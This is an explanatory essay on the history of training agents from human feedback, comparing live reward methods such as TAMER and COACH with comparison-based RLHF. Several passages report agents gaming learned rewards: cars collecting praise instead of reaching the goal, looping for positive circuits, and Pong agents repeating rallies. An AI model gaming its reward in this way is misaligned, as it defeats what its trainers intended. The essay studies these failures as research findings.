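A trainer's spontaneous reactions could provide feedback at no extra effort. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained points for picking up passengers and lost them for hitting roadblocks or parked cars. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, and the researchers didn't ask them to react. A network learned to guess from a viewer's face and head movements which event had just happened.

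In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used these guesses to work out what each kind of object was worth. It beat a random policy in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring values that would lead to the best behaviour. This is a modest result, since there were only three kinds of object to rank. Even people find faces hard to read, and when six of the researchers tried to rank the objects from the recordings, only one did clearly better than chance.

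Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used brain signals that occur when someone notices an error. A network estimated the probability of an error, and a simulated arm received 1 minus that probability as extra reward. The arm learned to move a can past obstacles about as well as with a detailed programmed reward. But the experiment doesn't show that a person could train the arm by watching it, because the brain recordings came from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot. It does show that a learner can tolerate an unreliable error detector.

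### Choosing when to ask, and what

If a person's attention is limited, the agent could ask for help only when needed. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a rule called SPARQ on a simulated arm that picks up a cube. The agent asks for help when its performance drops or stops improving, then waits before asking again.

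| When the arm asks | Final success rate | Share of the question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ needed half as many questions as an agent that asked at every step, but so did an agent that asked at random. The researchers say that the task was too simple for the timing to matter much. A program answered the questions by supplying the correct action. The study therefore provides little evidence about when to ask a person for approval or disapproval.

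Changing what the teacher is asked may save more effort than changing when they are asked. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) lets a teacher indicate how to improve an action, such as by turning further left. With simulated teachers, this needed about a fifth as many labels as good-or-bad scoring in a billiards game, and about a tenth as many in a navigation task. The researchers then gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes. Using these labels and a programmed reward, a policy learned to steer a four-legged robot in simulation, then guided the real robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. However, the teacher has to know how the action should change, as with the corrective version of COACH.

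### From scoring robots to taking over

In much recent work on physical robots, people take control when something goes wrong rather than score the robot's behavior. Welte and Rayyes (2025) survey this approach in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* and find that researchers still rarely use it for robot hands with many joints.

Some of these systems treat a takeover as a judgment as well as a demonstration. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students watched driving and manipulation agents with their predicted paths shown on a screen, and took over when a path looked wrong. Like Sophie's gaze, the display let them object before the agent made a mistake. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats takeovers as live preferences and combines them with a programmed reward for success. It trained a real Franka arm, a common research robot, on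 three tasks, though learning became harder as the tasks grew longer.

Takeovers are also less reliable than they look. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised simulated robots on three tasks. They sensibly tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, judged by an estimate of each action's long-run value. People seem to be better at noticing that something is wrong than at choosing the exact movement to fix it, which is an argument for keeping some form of evaluative feedback.

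### Letting a model do the judging

A model that can interpret images could also do the scoring. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses Google's Gemini to rate a robot's behaviour. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks by controlling a real Sawyer arm remotely. Gemini then rated the recordings, and a reward model learned from the ratings. With this reward model, the arm learned to sweep a bowl across a line, open a drawer and lift a banana. This method needs no human judge, but people still have to give demonstrations, which live feedback was supposed to avoid.

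*RoboLongR* (2026) needs fewer demonstrations, ten per task, to train a reward model and a starting policy. The robot then practises while the reward model scores its progress. The four real tasks include stacking three cups before moving them to a basket, and building an arch from blocks. These tasks are longer than most that people have taught by pressing keys.

An automatic judge can score millions of steps without fatigue, and it can start before the robot looks competent. But it can only apply a standard it has learned or that someone has described to it, so a person who wants her robot to keep a little further away from her still has to convey that preference.

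### The hardest task taught by real people

Atari Bowling and the Minecraft patrol are the hardest tasks in these studies where the agent had to learn from images and the trainer's signals alone. GUIDE's maze games are harder, and untrained people helped agents learn them, but those agents also had a programmed reward.

The strongest candidate for a harder task on a physical robot comes from *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023). A Franka arm had to pick up a toy, put it in a drawer and push the drawer shut. One person trained the arm on this task twice, pressing keys to signal good or bad. In another task, the arm picked up a broom and swept a toy into a dustpan.

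The system, called SEED, makes this manageable by giving the arm ready-made skills such as picking, placing and pushing, so it only has to learn which skill to use and where. Before the arm moves, the program marks its plan on a camera image. If the plan is to grasp the air beside the broom, the trainer presses "bad" and the arm stays still. Each signal refers to one decision, and early mistakes can't break anything. As in TAMER, a network learns to predict the trainer's signals. Most early plans are bad, so once the program has some good examples, it trains the network on equal numbers of good and bad ones.

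Hiranaka and colleagues report that SEED learned more efficiently and more safely than reinforcement learners without human feedback, although their simulated experiments used automatic feedback. On the real arm, a person provided almost all the guidance by pressing keys, apart from a small programmed penalty for using a skill far from any relevant object. But the arm received the positions of the toy and the drawer as numbers, so the person didn't have to teach it to locate them visually.

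## Why did this work stay small while training from human comparisons grew?

Some studies of live human reward involved plenty of people. The museum study of Infinite Mario had 561 trainers, and 254 users gave Cobot feedback. But each person's feedback shaped only one learner, and few learners got more than half an hour of it:

| Study | Task | Trainers | Training time per agent or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
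| Sophie's Kitchen, first study | Baking a simulated cake | 18 | About 30 minutes |
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | Tetris | 9 | About 15 minutes |
| Knox and Stone, first grid experiment | Finding the goal among 30 squares | 42 | 4 minutes at most |
| Knox and colleagues, Nexi robot | Five simple behaviours | 1 | 5 to 27 minutes |
| COACH on a TurtleBot | Five simple behaviours | 1 | Under 2 minutes |
| Warnell and colleagues, Deep TAMER | Atari Bowling | 9 | 15 minutes |
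| GUIDE | Bowling and two maze games | 50 | 10 minutes |

These times leave out practice sessions. Most of the agents stopped learning when their trainers left, so one trained for 15 minutes had only 15 minutes of experience.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues removed this limit in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their agents practised Atari games for the equivalent of more than a month of continuous play, using about five hours of human judgement per game.

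### Comparing clips

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but may not be able to demonstrate or score. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equal, or that she can't tell.
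3. A neural network called the *reward model* learns to predict those choices.

The reward model scores every step in each of two clips and adds up the scores for each clip. A formula that Pref-GUIDE later borrowed turns the two totals into a probability that the person prefers the first clip. With totals of 3 and 2, the probability is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 0.73. If the person chooses the second clip, the next update raises its total and lowers the first clip's total. The program also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time.

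To ask people fewer questions, the researchers trained three reward models and had people compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this method crude, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Contractors did most of the judging. They got a short description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. Each simulated robot task used 700 comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

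On the eight robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the programmed reward. Results on the seven Atari games were less consistent. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it did better than the same kind of learner trained on the score, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car.

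The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. On the standard tasks, each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any one game.

### From clips to chatbots

Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he and a colleague tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI took up the idea in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019.

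The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With a language model, a person compares two answers to the same prompt. The reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) lists the main applications, from text summarisation in 2019 to InstructGPT, ChatGPT and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow in 2022.

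Manning's *A Tiny History of RLHF* describes the core practices as stable, although researchers are still changing the details. The method in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the policy directly on comparisons. For each of two recorded runs, the program multiplies the probabilities the policy gives to the run's actions. Training then makes the preferred run more likely relative to the other. The method can also use comparisons of single states, which may be easier to collect because people only have to look at single frames of a video game. But Christiano and colleagues found that, in their robot tasks, single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

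### An hour of human attention

Comparisons are slower to give than live feedback. A Deep TAMER trainer gave about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, or about 4,000 an hour. Someone who takes three to five seconds per pair of clips makes 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour.

Comparisons let an agent do far more with each hour of human time. The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, at 15 steps per second of play, which would take about 930 hours at normal speed.

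| | Deep TAMER, Bowling | Comparisons, one Atari game |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 15 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Human judgements | About 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Agent's playing time | 15 minutes | About 930 hours |
| Playing time per hour of human time | 1 hour | About 185 hours |

The Deep TAMER trainers gave a signal every 25 steps. At that rate, a live trainer who watched all 50 million steps would press a key two million times. Watching eight hours a day, she would need almost four months to train an agent on one game.

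With comparisons, people see only a small fraction of the agent's steps. Each pair of clips covers 50 steps, so 5,500 pairs cover at most 275,000 steps, or about half of one percent of the total. (Christiano and colleagues say less than 1% in their preprint and about 0.1% in the conference version.) The agent played 16 copies of the game at once on a rented machine, and training took about a day. The researchers estimated that computing cost $25 and labour cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

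This is the best-supported explanation, and Christiano and colleagues give much the same one. They point out that COACH and the artificial arm learned only during episodes in which a person gave feedback, an approach that seemed infeasible for games that take thousands of hours to learn. But this doesn't fully explain why TAMER stayed small. TAMER had a model of the trainer's feedback from the start, and an agent could in principle have kept practising on that model after the trainer left.

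### Practising on a model of the trainer

Knox and Stone tried something very close to the 2017 method when they let cars practise on 19 stored models of trainers' feedback. The cars that gave more weight to future reward learned to collect praise instead of reaching the goal. The main differences were that the models came from key presses and that nobody updated them during practice.

The agents trained on comparisons were also far-sighted, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995, yet most of them learned their tasks, probably in part because comparisons cancel out surplus praise. If a rater is too generous by 0.5 per step, the totals for two 25-step clips both rise by 12.5, and the predicted choice stays the same. The program then shifts the predicted rewards so that they average zero.

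Christiano and colleagues also hid the ends of episodes from the agent. When an Atari game finished, a new one began, but the agent saw one continuous game. The end of an episode can reveal whether the agent has failed, and they wanted it to learn the task only from people. Knox and Stone had also recommended continuing tasks for far-sighted learners, but for a different reason.

They also tested how much the comparisons mattered by having a program give the reward model the true total reward for each clip instead of picking the better clip. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The researchers thought people would find it harder to give consistent scores than consistent comparisons, but this test couldn't show that because a program gave the scores.

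With the discount factor of 0 that Knox and Stone recommended, an agent can learn little on its own. In a square with four possible moves, it compares the predicted human reward for each and takes the move with the highest. More practice won't improve its choice, because only new feedback can change those predictions.

The trainer's skill at judging individual moves also limits the agent, although the agent can still play better than its trainer, as most of the Deep TAMER agents did.

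However, a discount factor of 0 limited live training mostly in tasks with a handful of actions, and it didn't stop RLHF from growing. Knox and colleagues point out that chatbot designers usually train each reply as a separate task and ignore its effect on the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. But there are far too many possible replies of several hundred words for a program to score them all and pick the best one, so the language model still has a lot to learn from the reward model even when only the current reply counts.

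### How long feedback stays useful

Live feedback may be harder to reuse than comparisons because it can depend on how the agent was behaving at the time and on the trainer's standards, which can shift during a session.

The instructions for comparing Atari clips reduced this problem, because a person could follow them without knowing how well the agent had played earlier. People were told to select the clip in which "better things happen", to judge only what they saw, and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

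But comparisons also go out of date. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, with a program giving the answers, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only from the agent's early play, so it gave poor guidance once the agent's behavior changed.

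The full method therefore collected comparisons throughout training, and the Atari version used only the latest 3,000. Human feedback went out of date in both approaches, but with comparisons a person could keep the reward model current without watching the agent all day.

### Features, robots and simulators

Hand-built features restricted the tasks that early TAMER agents could learn, but early comparison methods had the same limitation. Christiano and colleagues say they followed the same basic approach as the comparison methods Akrour and others published in 2012 and 2014. Those methods also used hand-built features, and their tasks were small grids or movements with only four degrees of freedom. People compared whole runs. By switching to short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

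The need for hand-built features helps explain why live training was small before 2017, but not why it stayed small afterwards. Deep networks removed that need for both approaches in 2017. Training from comparisons then grew enormously, while Deep TAMER's trainers still spent 15 minutes with one agent.

Physical robots are another obstacle, because they can't run faster than real time. Nexi's actions lasted at least 1.5 seconds each, so 50 million of them would take more than two years. But Tetris, Mountain Car, the grid and Sophie's Kitchen were simulations that a computer could have run much faster if a person hadn't needed to follow them. The Deep COACH trainers even had to slow Minecraft down.

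Warnell and colleagues present the small scale of live training as a strength. They note that the comparison method needs a simulator during training, about 10 million steps of practice and extremely powerful hardware. They say Deep TAMER learns within a few thousand steps and runs on an ordinary laptop. Fifteen minutes at 20 steps a second is 18,000 steps, which is more than a few thousand but still several hundred times fewer than 10 million. This is a good argument for live training for someone who owns one robot and has no simulator of her home.

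### Teaching one's own machine

A fifteen-minute session with one trainer was close to what many of these researchers wanted. In 2009, Knox and Stone hoped that people who couldn't program could teach agents the behaviour they preferred and change it later. In a 2015 video from the MIT Media Lab, Knox and colleagues presented TAMER as a way for people without technical skills to train a robot much as they would train a pet. Given that goal, the method grows when more people train their own machines.

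Christiano and colleagues also wanted people without expertise to be able to teach agents. But their contractors followed written instructions about what counted as good behaviour, and several could contribute to the same agent. This arrangement suits a company that makes one chatbot for everyone, because it can pay for thousands of hours of comparisons and spread the cost over all its users. Someone training her own robot has to provide all the feedback herself, and she may give up after fifteen minutes.

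The difference in aims is only part of the explanation, because the TAMER researchers were also interested in harder tasks. In 2009, Knox and Stone listed four expected benefits of human training, one of which was that agents could learn in more complex domains than they could alone. They tested the other three, and for future work they proposed using TAMER on tasks that ordinary reinforcement learners could not yet handle.

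### What RLHF took from TAMER

Knox and Stone's 2008 abstract described an agent that "models the human's reward function" and chooses actions using the model's predictions. So the idea of fitting a model to human feedback and using it in place of the person appeared in print nine years before the comparison paper.

Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER, COACH and the artificial arm, but describe their own algorithm as more similar to the earlier comparison methods. They say that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings, where an agent can learn the desired behaviour fairly quickly. They credit Akrour and others with the basic approach, and say that their way of asking for feedback closely follows a 2012 method by Wilson and others, who had tested it only with simulated answers.

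The links between people are also mostly within each tradition. The early TAMER papers and the 2017 comparison paper share no authors. According to Robohub's *Brad Knox*, Knox joined the research group of Cynthia Breazeal, co-creator of Sophie's Kitchen, after finishing his doctorate. Stone later worked on Deep TAMER. In a short history of his own involvement, Christiano mentions a post he wrote in 2015 and discussions with colleagues at OpenAI, but not TAMER. The omission is weak evidence against TAMER's influence, since people often forget where they first met an idea.

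Knox refers to his "early work pioneering reinforcement learning from human feedback" in *Brad Knox*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. The description is fair if the term covers any agent that learns from human judgements. But the citations show at most that TAMER was part of the background to chatbot training, not that the designers of that training got their method from it.

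The influence of training from comparisons on live-reward research is easier to document than the reverse. Warnell and colleagues discussed the comparison method within months of its publication, and Pref-GUIDE later converted live ratings into comparisons. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) relies heavily on the 2017 paper in its section on learning from preferences.

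### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Knox and Stone later also studied comparisons. In a 2023 paper with Hatgis-Kessell and others, they argue that RLHF's designers have misinterpreted people's choices.

The usual formula assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. Suppose a robot gets −1 for every move until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps away. Neither clip shows it arriving, so the rewards in each total −2. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but most people would surely prefer the one where the robot moves towards the goal.

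Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, or how much worse the agent did than it could have. Every step away from the goal adds two moves, one to take it and one to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4, while the first has a regret of 0. If people choose by regret, the predicted probability that they prefer the first clip is 0.98.

The regret of a single move is its *optimal advantage* with the sign reversed. The optimal advantage is the value of a move minus the value of the best available move, so it is 0 for the best move and negative for any other. (COACH uses a different advantage, which compares a move with the agent's usual behaviour and can be positive.)

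If people do choose this way, the network that designers call a reward model has learned the optimal advantage instead. The reinforcement learner then adds up advantages over time as if they were rewards. This mistake would be harmless if the advantages were perfectly accurate, because an agent's total can never exceed 0, and it gets 0 by always making the best move. The agent should even learn faster than with the original reward, because each mistake is penalized immediately. In 100 small tasks, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning learned faster from the advantages, even when they were only estimates.

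Comparisons can't determine where zero should be, because adding the same number to every step doesn't change a comparison between two clips of equal length. Suppose all the learned advantages are 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then counts as 1.5 instead of 0, and a step away counts as −0.5 instead of −2. Stepping forward and back earns 1 per round trip, so a learner with a discount factor of 1 will do this forever. This is the same positive circuit as in the TAMER experiments, but it arises here without anyone giving too much praise. If the advantages are too low, the agent will try to end the task as soon as possible, even when it should continue.

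A designer can avoid the problem by having the agent take the action with the highest learned advantage, without adding anything up. In the example, the robot compares 1.5 with −0.5 and walks to the goal. Knox and colleagues compared this rule with the usual method in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict the better method from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the task required the agent to reach an end.

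TAMER chooses actions by the same simple rule, but it learns from key presses instead of comparisons. Knox and colleagues also argue that chatbot training already works in much the same way, because it uses a discount factor of 0 and favours the reply with the highest score. If the score is an advantage, ignoring the rest of the conversation is justified, since an advantage already includes an action's later consequences. Knox and Stone had made the same argument for TAMER.

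This explanation of why RLHF works so well is elegant, but the evidence for it is limited. In the grid worlds, a program made the comparisons, always using regret. An earlier study by Knox and others found that regret predicted real people's choices better than total reward did, but the 2023 paper includes no experiment with a language model. Someone comparing two chatbot answers may judge only the answers, without considering where the conversation will go next.

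### Would live training have led to RLHF anyway?

A debate about Christiano's 2023 essay provides some evidence about what would have happened without the 2017 paper, although it was mainly about whether RLHF had sped up AI development too much. Christiano thought RLHF was bound to happen eventually, because companies would need it more as their language models improved. He expected the team behind ChatGPT would have developed it, or something equally good, without his work. He also thought training on examples of good conversations would have made ChatGPT almost as successful.

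One critic replied that no other laboratory focused on building more capable AI had set up its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. DeepMind's Sparrow is a possible counterexample, but DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger project on language models, had moved there. The known early systems therefore came largely from one network of people, so it is harder to be sure that others would have developed RLHF soon. But these people may have developed the method first, leaving others with no reason to invent it again.

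TAMER's researchers arguably already had most of the parts needed for RLHF. By 2014, Knox and Stone had trained a reinforcement learner on stored models of human feedback and found that continuing tasks could prevent positive circuits. Deep TAMER added a deep network three years later, but it kept the discount factor at 0 and argued against relying on simulators and long training runs, so the work was not heading towards RLHF. Christiano recalls that before 2017, despite the live-training experiments, most machine learning researchers he spoke to still considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

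Even without the 2017 paper, someone would probably have trained language models on human comparisons, since earlier comparison methods were public and chatbots gave companies a strong reason to try them. The idea would have been less likely to come from researchers working on live reward, who mostly wanted to help one person teach one agent quickly.
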